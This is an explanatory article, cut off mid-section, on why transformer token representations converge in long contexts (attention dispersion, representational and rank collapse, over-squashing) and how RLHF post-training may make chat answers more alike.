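# Loss of distinct token representations in long contexts, and the sameness of RLHF-tuned chat answers

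## What a token representation is and what RLHF does

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further, partly on human judgements about which answers are better. Researchers have claimed that the internal vectors a model computes for its input become harder to tell apart as the input grows, and that training on human preferences makes a chat model's typical answers more alike.

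### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. Given the input "the dog chased the", such a model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; here there are four. For each token, it then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, in a learned table with one row per vocabulary entry. The model's layers update each vector in turn, a process that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes as a running sum. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) is typical, with 4,096 entries in each vector and 32 layers. The vector that a model holds for one token at one layer is the token representation, or hidden state.

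The two occurrences of "the" start with exactly the same vector. Any later difference between them comes from their positions and the words around them, through attention. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that attention is the only mechanism in a transformer that mixes information between tokens.

For the second "the", the model computes a raw score against each token up to and including itself. One learned matrix turns the current token's vector into a "query", another turns each available token's vector into a "key", and the score $s_{ij}$ is the dot product of query and key (multiply entry by entry, add up the products), scaled by a constant. Later tokens are off limits, so the first "the" can attend only to itself. The softmax function then converts the scores into attention weights:

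$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Suppose the raw scores for "the", "dog", "chased" and "the" are 0, 2, 2 and 1. The weights are then about 0.05, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.15. The logit spread is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, here 2. Since the weights must sum to 1, adding a fifth token would reduce the weights of the other four.

Next comes a weighted average. The model passes each token's vector through one more learned matrix and adds up the results in proportion to the weights, so that "dog" and "chased" supply most of what the second "the" receives. A layer does this many times in parallel, in separate attention heads with their own matrices, and sums the outcomes. It then adds the total to the old vector instead of replacing it; this is the residual connection. A feed-forward network, which works on each token separately, makes a second addition. *A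 Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole update in one line:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Averaging tends to make vectors more alike, and the residual connection works against that because each token's earlier vector stays in the sum. A large enough addition can still swamp an old component, so *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* overstates the case when it treats the additive form as a guarantee that information survives from layer to layer.

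After the last layer, the model normalises the final token's vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for each vocabulary entry. A second softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The program samples a token from them (perhaps "cat"), appends it to the input, and repeats the process. Only the last position can use the entire input, because each earlier position has no access to the tokens after it. The model therefore predicts the next token from a single vector of fixed size, whether the input has four tokens or a hundred thousand.

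### From a base model to a chat model

A base model has learned only to predict text, so it answers a question with whatever continuation its training text makes probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with Florida politics, plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on Llama 3.1, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. The lost variety does no harm in that case. The second claim, about the sameness of chat answers, matters for requests that many different answers would satisfy.

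The standard RLHF recipe goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. In the data they used for comparing answers, 45.6% of requests asked for a piece of writing and 11.2% for brainstorming, so more than half were open-ended.

Their first stage was supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers continued ordinary next-token training on those answers.

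The second stage produced a reward model. For each of some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine answers, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. The researchers then took a fine-tuned language model, removed its output layer, and trained it to return a single number $r$ for a prompt and an answer. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

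$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

A score gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. But a single score has to represent raters who often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual formal framework, which assumes a single human whose desires fit one reward function, and warn that it departs from reality in several ways.

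Reinforcement learning is the third stage, and it gives RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) its name. The model writes an answer to one of about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the complete answer, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Leaving aside an optional term that mixes in ordinary text prediction, the quantity to maximise is the average of

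$$r - \beta \, (\log p_{\text{new}} - \log p_{\text{ref}})$$

over many prompts and the model's own answers to them. Here $r$ is the reward model's score for an answer, $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the reference model gives it. The reference model is a frozen copy from the end of supervised fine-tuning. The second term is the KL penalty. (The average difference between the two logarithms is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.) If training has made an answer ten times as probable as it was in the reference model, the penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ costs 0.23 points of reward, and with $\beta = 1$ it costs 2.3. Ouyang and colleagues added it to keep the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. It also holds the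 model near the reference model's range of answers, to an extent that depends on $\beta$.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on the preference pairs with a simple classification-style loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The loss raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. Lambert derives this loss from the same objective, with the same $\beta$.

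Post-training is all the training done after the base model. Preference training is now one component of it, though people often use "RLHF" to mean the whole process. Lambert lists supervised fine-tuning, preference training and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and notes that leading models go through many rounds. A difference in variety between a base model and a finished chat model is therefore an effect of post-training as a whole. To attribute it to preference training, researchers have to compare the checkpoints in between.

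### Why neither claim implies the other

The first claim is about how a model's token representations, the vectors it computes for each token, change as the input gets longer while the parameters stay fixed. The claim doesn't depend on human preferences, so it should hold for base models as well as chat models.

The second claim is about text, which can be "more alike" in three ways, even when the prompt is only ten words long. Repeated samples from one model on one prompt can resemble each other, one model's answers to different prompts can share their structure and phrasing, or different models can give the same answer to the same prompt.

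A model converts its final vector into a probability distribution and draws the next word from it at random, so the similarity of two final vectors doesn't determine how varied the sampled answers will be. If two long documents produce nearly the same final vector, the model assigns nearly the same probabilities after both, but repeated samples will still vary a good deal if those probabilities are spread over a hundred words. Conversely, a chat model may compute clearly distinct vectors for "tell me a joke" and "tell me something funny", but the output layer can still map both to a distribution with 95% of its mass on the same opening word.

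Loss of distinct token representations could make chat answers more alike across prompts, but only when the prompts are long and differ slightly. If the vectors for two such prompts become indistinguishable, the model cannot respond to the difference between them, and its answers to both come from the same distribution. This cannot explain why one short prompt repeatedly yields the same answer, or why answers agree between different companies' models, whose vectors do not share a coordinate system.

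### Measures for vectors and for answers

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding 10 to every entry gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose cosine similarity is 220/221, or about 0.995, but the distance between them is still $\sqrt{2}$. A high cosine similarity can thus come from a large component that all the vectors share, with the differences between them intact. Whether the model can still use those differences depends on how it processes the vectors next. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries, which would remove this offset, but Ferrando and colleagues note that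 Llama 2 and other models use a variant without that subtraction.

The second measure is the distance between token representations, which Barbero and colleagues use to define two kinds of collapse. In rank collapse, all the token representations of one input lie close to their average. For representational collapse, they repeat the last token of an input and measure the distance between the final-layer vectors of the two copies as the text before them grows. No token can attend to what comes after it, so the first copy's vector is exactly what the model would have computed if the input had ended there. The measure therefore compares the last-token representations of two inputs, one a token longer than the other. Distance also has a weakness, because it scales with the length of the vectors, so a distance of 5 may be large at one layer and trivial at another.

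Attention entropy is computed from the attention weights rather than the vectors. It equals $-\sum_j a_{ij} \log_2 a_{ij}$, which is 0 when one token has all the weight and greatest when every token has an equal share. The four weights in the "dog" example have an entropy of 1.69 bits, against a maximum of 2. For a thousand tokens the maximum is almost 10 bits, so raw entropy can rise with input length just because there are more tokens to attend to. Dividing by the maximum helps correct for this.

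The measures for answers are cruder. One is the share of word sequences that are distinct. For example, "the sky is blue" and "the sky is grey" contain six two-word sequences, of which four are different, so the score is 0.67. This measure detects repeated phrasing but counts a paraphrase as new. Another is the number of different answers in a sample of, say, a hundred replies to "name a city". This works well for short replies, but for stories or advice, somebody has to decide when two texts count as the same answer.

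Average embedding similarity works for longer texts. A separate model turns each answer into a text embedding, a single vector for the whole text, often by averaging the representations of its tokens (mean pooling). The score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. This measure can detect paraphrases, but it is affected by the embedding model's quirks, including sensitivity to text length. The vectors come from the embedding model, not the chat model that wrote the answers, so a high score is not evidence that the chat model's token representations have collapsed.

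### What different kinds of evidence can show

Evidence on the first claim comes from mathematical proofs, measurements inside trained models, and tests of performance on long inputs. A proof establishes what must happen under its assumptions as inputs grow without limit, but usually does not show whether the problem starts at a thousand tokens or a billion. Measurements can find that length for a given model, but similar vectors do not necessarily lead to bad answers. Performance tests evaluate the answers directly, though a model may fail on long inputs for other reasons, such as having seen few of them in training. An experiment that changes only the attention rule and then repeats the test gives better evidence about the cause.

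For the second claim, the closest thing to an experiment is to sample from the same model before and after each training stage. Comparisons of deployed chat models cover the systems people use, but they can show how similar the answers are and rarely why, because most developers do not publish their full training process. Attempts to fix the sameness also provide evidence about its cause. If a change to the preference data or to $\beta$ restores variety at equal quality, that component was probably part of the problem. If a differently worded prompt is enough, the model could still produce the other answers, and training had only made them less likely under the usual wording.

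## Why theory predicts that representations converge in long inputs

Attention weights sum to 1 however long the input is, so a longer input divides the same total among more tokens. Raw scores in a transformer are bounded, so no token's score can keep rising fast enough to hold most of that total as the input grows. The mathematical argument that representations converge starts from this bound.

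### Dispersion

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove the consequence in a few lines. Suppose that all $n$ raw scores lie between a lowest value $m$ and a highest value $M$, and write $\delta = M - m$ for the logit spread. In the softmax formula for a token's weight, the numerator is at most $e^M$, and the denominator has $n$ terms, each of them at least $e^m$. Dividing gives an upper bound of $e^{\delta}/n$, and swapping the two extremes gives a lower bound, so that for every token $k$

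$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \le a_k \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

If $\delta$ stays the same as the number of tokens $n$ grows, every weight is of order $1/n$, which is called dispersion. If the softmax first divides the scores by a temperature $\theta$, $\delta/\theta$ replaces $\delta$.

The attention scores stay within fixed limits because the vocabulary is finite, so all the starting vectors fit inside a region of fixed size. The feed-forward network is a continuous function, so it maps a closed, bounded region to another closed, bounded region. Attention computes weighted averages, which stay inside the smallest convex region containing the vectors being averaged. A residual connection adds one bounded vector to another. After each layer, the vectors therefore lie in a region whose size depends on the model's parameters and not on the input length $n$. Queries and keys are linear functions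 of those vectors, so their dot products are bounded too. Therefore, for any positive threshold $\varepsilon$, there is an input length beyond which every attention weight in the head is below $\varepsilon$.

The theorem covers only heads that attend to the whole input. It doesn't apply to a head that attends to just the last 4,096 tokens, because the number of tokens competing for attention never exceeds 4,096. It also doesn't apply when a position scheme subtracts a penalty that keeps growing with distance, because the scores then have no lower bound.

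The bound $e^{\delta}/n$ can exceed 1, which makes it useless for sharp heads. A tighter one follows from the same ingredients. A token's weight is greatest when it has the highest score and all $n-1$ others have the lowest, so at temperature 1

$$a_k \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta} + n - 1}$$

To find realistic values of $\delta$, Veličković and colleagues ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through two of Google's open-weight models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B. The spread in Gemma 2B's heads ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 and averaged 5.69. In Gemma 7B it ranged from 0.09 to 32.74, with an average of 5.82. Putting these values into the tighter bound gives the largest weight that one token could have:

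| Logit spread | At 4,000 tokens | At 1,000,000 tokens | Length at which the bound reaches one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.69 (Gemma 2B, average) | 0.07 | 0.0003 | about 300 |
| 14.78 (Gemma 2B, sharpest head) | 0.998 | 0.72 | about 2.6 million |
| 32.74 (Gemma 7B, sharpest head) | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | about 165 trillion |

A typical head in Gemma 2B thus cannot concentrate on one token even at 4,000 tokens, while the model's sharpest head could still do so at a million. These estimates assume that the spread stays at the value measured on one file. Adding tokens cannot narrow the gap between a given query's highest and lowest scores, so the true spread at a million tokens may well be larger, up to a limit that the theorem guarantees but does not specify.

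Dispersion also need not make the weights equal. If two tokens' scores differ by 5.69, their weights keep a ratio of about 296 to 1 at every length. If 1% of the tokens have the top score and the rest have the lowest, that 1% together holds about 75% of the weight, whether the input has a thousand tokens or a billion. But as the input grows, a head loses the ability to single out a fixed number of tokens. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero and colleagues describe the theorem as convergence to "pure mixing", which overstates the result if the phrase means equal shares.

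Some tasks depend on a fixed number of tokens. One example is reporting the largest item in a list, using a model with one attention head. If the list has one large item and $n-1$ copies of a smaller one, the head's output is a weighted average of two vectors, and the large item's share shrinks like $1/n$. Once that share falls below the precision of the computer's arithmetic, the output is the same as for a list with no large item, so the model must get at least one of the two lists wrong. Veličković and colleagues show that this must happen by the time $n$ exceeds $e^{\delta}/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the gap between 1 and the next number that the machine can represent. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, that gap is 1/128. A spread $\delta$ of 5.69 then gives about 38,000 items, and a spread of 14.78 gives about 336 million. These are the lengths by which errors become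 unavoidable, and errors can begin much earlier.

A small experiment in the same paper shows such a decline. Veličković and colleagues trained a one-head model on sets of 5 to 16 items to name which of ten classes the largest item belonged to. It was right 98.6% of the time at 16 items, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384, which is close to guessing. The head's weights spread out as the sets grew, but the task also got harder because the items' values came from a fixed range between 0 and 1. The average gap between the largest and second largest values therefore fell from 1/17 at 16 items to 1/16,385 at 16,384. Some errors occurred because a wrong item received the highest score, which sharper attention would not correct.

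### How spread-out weights pull vectors together

Dispersion describes attention weights, so a further step is needed to show that token vectors converge. That step is simplest in a model without residual connections in which every token can attend to every other. If all heads in one layer average evenly over the input, every token gets the same vector. All attention scores in the next layer are then equal, and no later layer can recover a difference. Veličković and colleagues point out that this argument does not hold for models that have residual connections or prevent tokens from attending to later ones. Some differences between tokens survive in those models, and later layers can enlarge them.

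In *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified layer that keeps the residual connection. The input is $n$ token vectors with the same cosine similarity $\rho$ between every pair. The query, key and value matrices leave vectors unchanged, so the attention score between two tokens is their cosine similarity. The layer multiplies all scores by $\gamma \log n$, where $\gamma$ is a constant and the logarithm is natural. Some long-context models use this kind of multiplier to keep attention sharp.

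A token's cosine similarity with itself is 1, so its own term in the softmax sum is $e^{\gamma \log n} = n^{\gamma}$. Each other token contributes $n^{\gamma\rho}$, and there are $n-1$ of them, for a total of about $n^{1+\gamma\rho}$. As $n$ grows, the larger exponent wins. The two are equal when $\gamma = 1 + \gamma\rho$, which puts the threshold at

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Below the threshold, each token receives the average of all tokens. Above it, each token attends only to itself. At the threshold, each token receives half of its own vector plus half of the average.

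If $\rho = 0.5$, tokens have length 1, and a residual connection adds the old vector back at full strength, the threshold is $\gamma = 2$. Below it, each new vector is the old one plus the average. In the limit, two such vectors have a dot product of $4\rho = 2$ and each has a squared length of $1 + 3\rho = 2.5$, so one layer raises their cosine similarity from 0.5 to $2/2.5 = 0.8$. At the threshold the same calculation gives 0.64, and above it the cosine stays at 0.5. Without the residual connection, the three values would be 1, 0.8 and 0.5, so below the threshold a single layer would merge all the tokens.

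Below the threshold, tokens also become more similar with each layer. Applying the formula again to the output vectors gives a cosine of about 0.91 after two layers and 0.96 after three. The threshold rises as the tokens converge, from 2 at a cosine of 0.5 to 5 at 0.8, so a multiplier that was too small for the first layer falls even further short in the next.

This threshold and the dispersion bound express the same condition. In Chen and colleagues' model, a token's own score leads the others by $(1-\rho)\,\gamma \log n$, and at the threshold this lead equals $\log n$. The tighter dispersion bound reaches one half when $\delta = \log(n-1)$. In both cases, one token among $n$ can keep a substantial share of the attention only if its lead is about $\log n$, which is 8.3 at 4,000 tokens and 13.8 at a million. Ordinary attention has no multiplier that grows with length, so in this model it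 always falls below the threshold when the input is long enough.

Equal cosines between all pairs require at least as many dimensions as tokens, so vectors with 4,096 entries could represent at most 4,096 tokens. Chen and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which cosines may vary between $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$. When $\gamma$ is below $1/(1-\rho_1)$, tokens contract, meaning that the smallest cosine in the set rises. Attention leaves them unchanged when $\gamma$ is above $1/(1-\rho_2)$. Under a further assumption about the distribution of cosines, there is a middle range of $\gamma$ where each token attends to a small group of similar tokens, which is closer to what a useful head does. Simulations of one layer with random vectors showed the predicted transition, and it was sharper in higher dimensions.

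The choice of matrices matters more for interpreting the result. Because the matrices leave vectors unchanged, every token's best match is itself, and sharp attention does nothing. In a trained model, learned matrices can make a different token the best match, so sharp attention can move information between tokens. The theoretical model is therefore a good guide to when averaging takes over, but much less useful for predicting what happens when it doesn't.

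### Why the critical scale differs between models

The multiplier's required growth rate differs in other mathematical models. Chen and colleagues discuss earlier work that treats the scores as correlated Gaussian random numbers and finds a critical multiplier of order $\sqrt{\log n}$. A rough argument with independent scores shows why. The highest of $n$ standard Gaussian numbers is about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$, or 3.7 for a thousand tokens and 5.3 for a million, so the gap between the highest score and a typical one grows with the input. Multiplying the scores by another factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ makes this gap of order $\log n$. Gaussian scores have no upper limit, so this model doesn't meet the dispersion lemma's assumption that scores are bounded.

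Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, arrive at a much larger scale. They fix one query, scatter $n$ keys at random over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and let $n$ grow with $d$ fixed. With a multiplier $\beta$, softmax gives similar weights to keys whose scores differ by about $1/\beta$ or less. Near the query, these keys lie in a patch of radius about $1/\sqrt{\beta}$. The sphere's surface has $d-1$ dimensions, so the patch contains on the order of $n\beta^{-(d-1)/2}$ keys. This number stays near 1 only if $\beta$ grows like $n^{2/(d-1)}$. At that rate, a handful of the nearest keys keep sizeable shares of the attention. If $\beta$ grows faster, all the weight ends up on the single nearest key, and if it grows more slowly, every individual weight goes to zero.

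| Model | Highest scores as the input grows | Critical multiplier | Increase from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | A fixed gap separates the best match from the rest | $\log n$ | 2 times |
| Gaussian scores | The best match pulls away from the typical score | $\sqrt{\log n}$ | 1.4 times |
| Bruno and colleagues, 5 dimensions | Near-matches crowd in around the query | $n^{1/2}$ | 32 times |
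| Bruno and colleagues, 65 dimensions | The same, much more slowly | $n^{1/32}$ | 1.2 times |

Bruno and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the geometry of the scores, and the derivations support this, since each formula is correct under its own assumption about how many tokens come close to being the best match. Bruno and colleagues' scale also depends heavily on the dimension of the surface on which the keys lie near the query, which can be far lower than the number of components in the key vectors. The formulas omit constant factors, so they show how fast a multiplier must grow but not what its value should be.

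Their analysis of the slow-growing case also shows that dispersion does not always destroy information. If $\beta$ grows, but more slowly than the critical rate, each weight goes to zero, but the head's output converges to what the head would return for a key that matched the query exactly, because the head averages over an increasing number of keys that lie closer and closer to the query. This would be enough for a head that can use any of many equivalent tokens, but not for one that needs a particular token among many similar ones.

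### Two inputs with nearly the same final vector

A model's outputs for two inputs can differ only if the inputs produce different final vectors at the last position. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transformers need glasses!* that if two texts are identical except that the second repeats the last token, their last-token representations become arbitrarily close as the shared text grows. They call this representational collapse.

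The theorem assumes that token representations stay within fixed limits and that the effect of position on the scores fades to zero with distance. The proof compares the two last positions layer by layer:

1. Both positions contain the same token, so they start with the same vector, and the residual connection adds the same thing to each.
2. The second input has one extra token, whose attention weight goes to zero by dispersion.
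3. The weights on the shared text also become the same in both inputs. Moving the last position one step further away changes the scores of distant tokens less and less, and distant tokens make up nearly all of a long text.
4. The attention outputs therefore converge, and the continuous feed-forward network takes nearby vectors to nearby vectors. The same argument then applies to the next layer.

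A single attention head with equal scores, which averages its inputs, shows the size of the effect. Suppose the first input is $n-1$ zeros followed by a 1, and the second is the same zeros followed by two 1s. The 1s make up $1/n$ of the first average and $2/(n+1)$ of the second, a difference of 0.08 when $n$ is 10 and 0.001 when $n$ is 1,000. In bfloat16, numbers just above 1 are 1/128 apart, so if the shares for $n = 1{,}000$ are each added to a residual entry of 1, both results round to 1.

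The argument depends on both inputs ending in the same repeated token. If they ended in different tokens, the residual connection would carry the different starting vectors to the output, and the representations would not have to converge. This makes one step in Veličković and colleagues' paper weaker than the rest. They sketch an argument that deep transformers, even with residual connections, must eventually confuse a long run of identical tokens with the same run ending in a different token. But the model would then predict from the vector of that different token, and they do not explain how its starting vector would disappear from the sum.

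Barbero and colleagues show why the condition on position matters too. If the scores run 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on for one input, and 0, 1, 0, 1 for the other, each weight still shrinks like $1/n$, but the absolute differences between the two sets of weights always add up to about 0.92, out of a possible 2. A position scheme that shifted the scores like this could keep the inputs distinguishable at any length. Current models do not automatically meet the condition. Many use rotary position encoding, which makes each score a sum of cosine waves in the distance between two tokens, and these waves do not shrink as that distance grows. But the condition is stronger than necessary for highly repetitive text, because shifting weight from one token to an identical one leaves the average unchanged.

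Counting is the task most directly affected, because the two inputs contain different numbers of the final token, and a model that cannot distinguish them must miscount at least one. Part of the difficulty does not depend on length. In a transformer with no position information in which every token attends to every other, each digit has exactly the same representation in "10" as in "1100", because attention preserves the proportions of the digits but not their counts. Position information and backward-only attention remove this exact equality.

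### Over-squashing

Representational collapse concerns a special pair of inputs. The same paper contains a more general result about how strongly the final vector $y_n$ can respond to a small change in the starting vector $v_i$ of any one token. The measure is the size of the derivative of $y_n$ with respect to $v_i$. A change at position $i$ can reach the last position by many routes. In each of the $L$ layers it can stay where it is, through the residual connection, or move to a later position that attends to its current one. The theorem bounds the sensitivity by a sum over all these routes:

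$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i} \right\rVert \le C \sum_{i \le k_1 \le \dots \le k_{L-1} \le n} \bar a^{(L)}_{n,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar a^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1} \, \bar a^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

Here $k_1, k_2, \dots$ are the positions along a route. Each factor $\bar a_{j,k}$ is the attention weight that position $j$ gives position $k$, divided by a constant for normalisation, plus 1 if $j$ and $k$ are the same position. $C$ collects the remaining constants. When the bound is small for some token, too little of that token's information can reach the end, and the model is said to have over-squashed it.

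With five tokens and three layers, there are 15 routes from the first token to the last position but only one from the last token, which must stay at that position in every layer. A token's share of the total bound also depends on how strong its routes are. If every position spreads its attention evenly and the normalisation constant is 1, the five tokens account for 33%, 20%, 14%, 11% and 22% of the bound, in order. The last token has a larger share than the three middle tokens because its single route has the residual connection at every step. With 32 layers instead of three, the first token's share rises above 99.9%. Barbero and colleagues prove that as the number of layers goes to infinity, the final vector depends only on the first token. Their proof also assumes that attention is the same in every layer and that the constants take particular values.

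They use the bound to explain why models often retrieve information more easily from the start of a text than from the middle. That is plausible, but an upper bound can only show that a token has little influence. If the bound is large, the token's actual influence could still be small.

A bigger limitation is that the derivation treats attention weights as fixed. In a real model, changing a token also changes its attention scores. If someone edits one word of a long contract so that it answers the question at the end of the prompt, the attention head that retrieves the answer may give that word far more weight than before. The bound does not account for this change. Barbero and colleagues made the assumption to keep the formula readable, and they note that the method would work without it but give a more complicated result.

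### Rank collapse, and the difference between depth and length

An older result concerns all the tokens of one input together. Barbero and colleagues credit it to Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, who showed in *Attention is not all you need* (2021) that pure attention loses rank doubly exponentially with depth. If each layer squared the remaining distance between tokens, for instance, a distance of 0.1 would become 0.01, then 0.0001, then 0.00000001. The name "rank collapse" comes from linear algebra. Stack the token representations as the rows of a matrix, and if all the rows are equal, the matrix has rank 1. The usual measure is

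$$\left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert v_i - \bar v \rVert^2 \right)^{1/2}$$

where $v_i$ is now token $i$'s vector at the final layer and $\bar v$ is the average over all tokens. Because the sum has one term per token, this quantity depends on length even when nothing else changes. If every token is 0.01 from the average, it is 0.1 for a hundred tokens and 10 for a million. Comparisons between lengths should divide it by $\sqrt{n}$.

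Rank collapse implies representational collapse. If the measure is below $\Delta/2$, each token lies within $\Delta/2$ of the average, so any two tokens, including the two copies of a repeated last token, lie within $\Delta$ of each other.

Representational collapse can occur without rank collapse. For example, the final-layer vectors in a text of a thousand tokens could alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1), except that the last two tokens are copies of each other with vectors very close to (0, 1). The two copies are almost indistinguishable, as representational collapse requires, but every token's vector is still about 0.7 from the average, so the rank-collapse measure is about 22.

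Barbero and colleagues distinguish classic rank collapse, which occurs as layers are added while the number of tokens stays fixed, from representational collapse, which occurs as the text grows while the number of layers stays fixed. The distinction is useful but not strict. Chen and colleagues also use the term "rank collapse" when a single layer merges all the tokens as their number $n$ goes to infinity, which happens in their model without a residual connection.

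The two results also differ in how far they apply to real models. According to Barbero and colleagues, full rank collapse occurs only in linear systems, while the proof of representational collapse includes feed-forward networks and residual connections. But that proof establishes much less, because it covers only texts with a repeated ending. Neither theorem shows that two ordinary documents with different endings must produce similar final vectors.

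### From limits to actual lengths

None of these limits gives the length at which a trained model fails. Under the dispersion bound, for example, the logit spread must be about 10.5 at 4,000 tokens and 16.0 at a million for a token to keep 90% of a head's attention when all the others have the lowest score. Every tenfold increase in length adds only 2.3 to the required spread. A model built for a fixed maximum length could therefore avoid dispersion in the heads that need to be sharp, if training made their query and key matrices large enough.

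Veličković and colleagues suggest why training might not make attention heads sharp enough for long inputs. Once a head is sharp on the lengths in its training data, the training signal for making it sharper almost vanishes, and errors in the data discourage very large parameters. A head trained only on short texts may therefore have just enough spread in its attention scores to be sharp on short texts. Adaptive temperature and multipliers that grow with $\log n$ are meant to add the missing sharpness when the input gets longer.

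The theorem on representational collapse leaves an even larger gap, because it gives no rate of convergence. It guarantees that two vectors come within any chosen distance for large enough $n$, but how large depends on the parameters, the position scheme and the text. A small distance is also not harmful in itself, because a later layer or the output matrix can multiply a difference of 0.001 by a thousand, as long as rounding has not already removed it. Whether rounding removes it at ten thousand tokens or ten million depends on the distances inside a particular model, such as those that Barbero and colleagues measured in Gemma 7B, and on attention patterns that slow the mixing between tokens, such as heavy attention to the first token.

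## What attention and hidden states look like in trained models

Barbero and colleagues looked for representational collapse in Gemma 7B, Google's 2024 model. They asked it to count the ones in a string of ones, asked again with one more 1 at the end, and compared the last token's final-layer vectors from the two prompts. At about 50 digits, the largest difference between matching entries was already close to machine precision, the smallest difference the number format can record.

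When random digits preceded the final ones, the vectors converged later, though the distance between them still tended to shrink as the string grew. A simple average suggests why variety helps. Adding a 1 to a string of ones leaves the share of ones at 100%, but adding a 1 to 50 digits that include five ones raises the share from 10% to 11.8%, which changes the output of an attention head that averages over the string.

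In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the two vectors well apart. A likely reason is that a head that attends to the previous token gives a 1 directly after a comma a different vector from a 1 after another 1, however long the string is.

Language models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, where the gap between representable numbers grows with their size. In bfloat16, the gap is about 0.00006 near 0.01, 1/128 just above 1, and 0.5 near 100. Two vectors become identical only when every pair of matching entries rounds to the same number, so a small entry can preserve a difference that a large one loses. A distance near machine precision therefore may mean that the model has lost the distinction between two vectors, but doesn't prove it.

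Barbero and colleagues predict from their theory that quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits to save time and memory, will make inputs indistinguishable at shorter lengths. How strongly this applies depends on what the developer quantises. Many quantised models store only their parameters in fewer bits and still compute token vectors in 16 bits.

The convergence doesn't depend on Gemma's training. Barbero and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with random queries, keys and values, and its last-token vectors also converged, at similar lengths under four ways of handling position. This suggests that the architecture causes the convergence. But a long run of one repeated token is close to the worst case for a transformer, and ordinary prose rarely contains anything like it.

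### How widely attention spreads

Veličković and colleagues looked for attention dispersion in Gemma 2B. They asked the model for the largest number in a list and computed the attention entropy of each head in the first layer as the list grew. The entropy rose with the number of items, as the theory predicts.

The result is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First-layer heads work on token vectors that contain no context yet, so they may not be the heads that pick out the largest number. Entropy can also rise while a head stays focused on one token. If a head always gives 90% of its attention to one token and divides the rest evenly, going from 16 tokens to 1,024 raises its entropy from 0.86 to 1.47 bits.

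For natural text, *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) uses a more practical measure, the number of tokens a model needs to attend to in order to predict nearly as well as it does with full attention. The researchers tested each model on 50 web documents, varying the length from 256 to 2,048 tokens and always scoring predictions of the same final 128 tokens. As the text grew, the models needed more tokens to keep their loss within 5% of the loss with full attention, but those tokens made up a smaller fraction of the context.

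The number of tokens these models needed grew with the length of the text, but less than proportionally. It would stay constant in a perfectly sharp model and grow in proportion to length in a model that averaged over everything. Part of the growth is probably harmless, because a longer text contains more useful tokens, and the full models did predict better with more context. The rest could come from added tokens outranking useful ones that were already there. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes, and it stops at 2,048 tokens, which is short by current standards.

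### Attention sinks

Many heads in trained models concentrate their attention on a token with little content, called an attention sink. The sink is usually the first token in the input, often a special token that only marks the start of the text.

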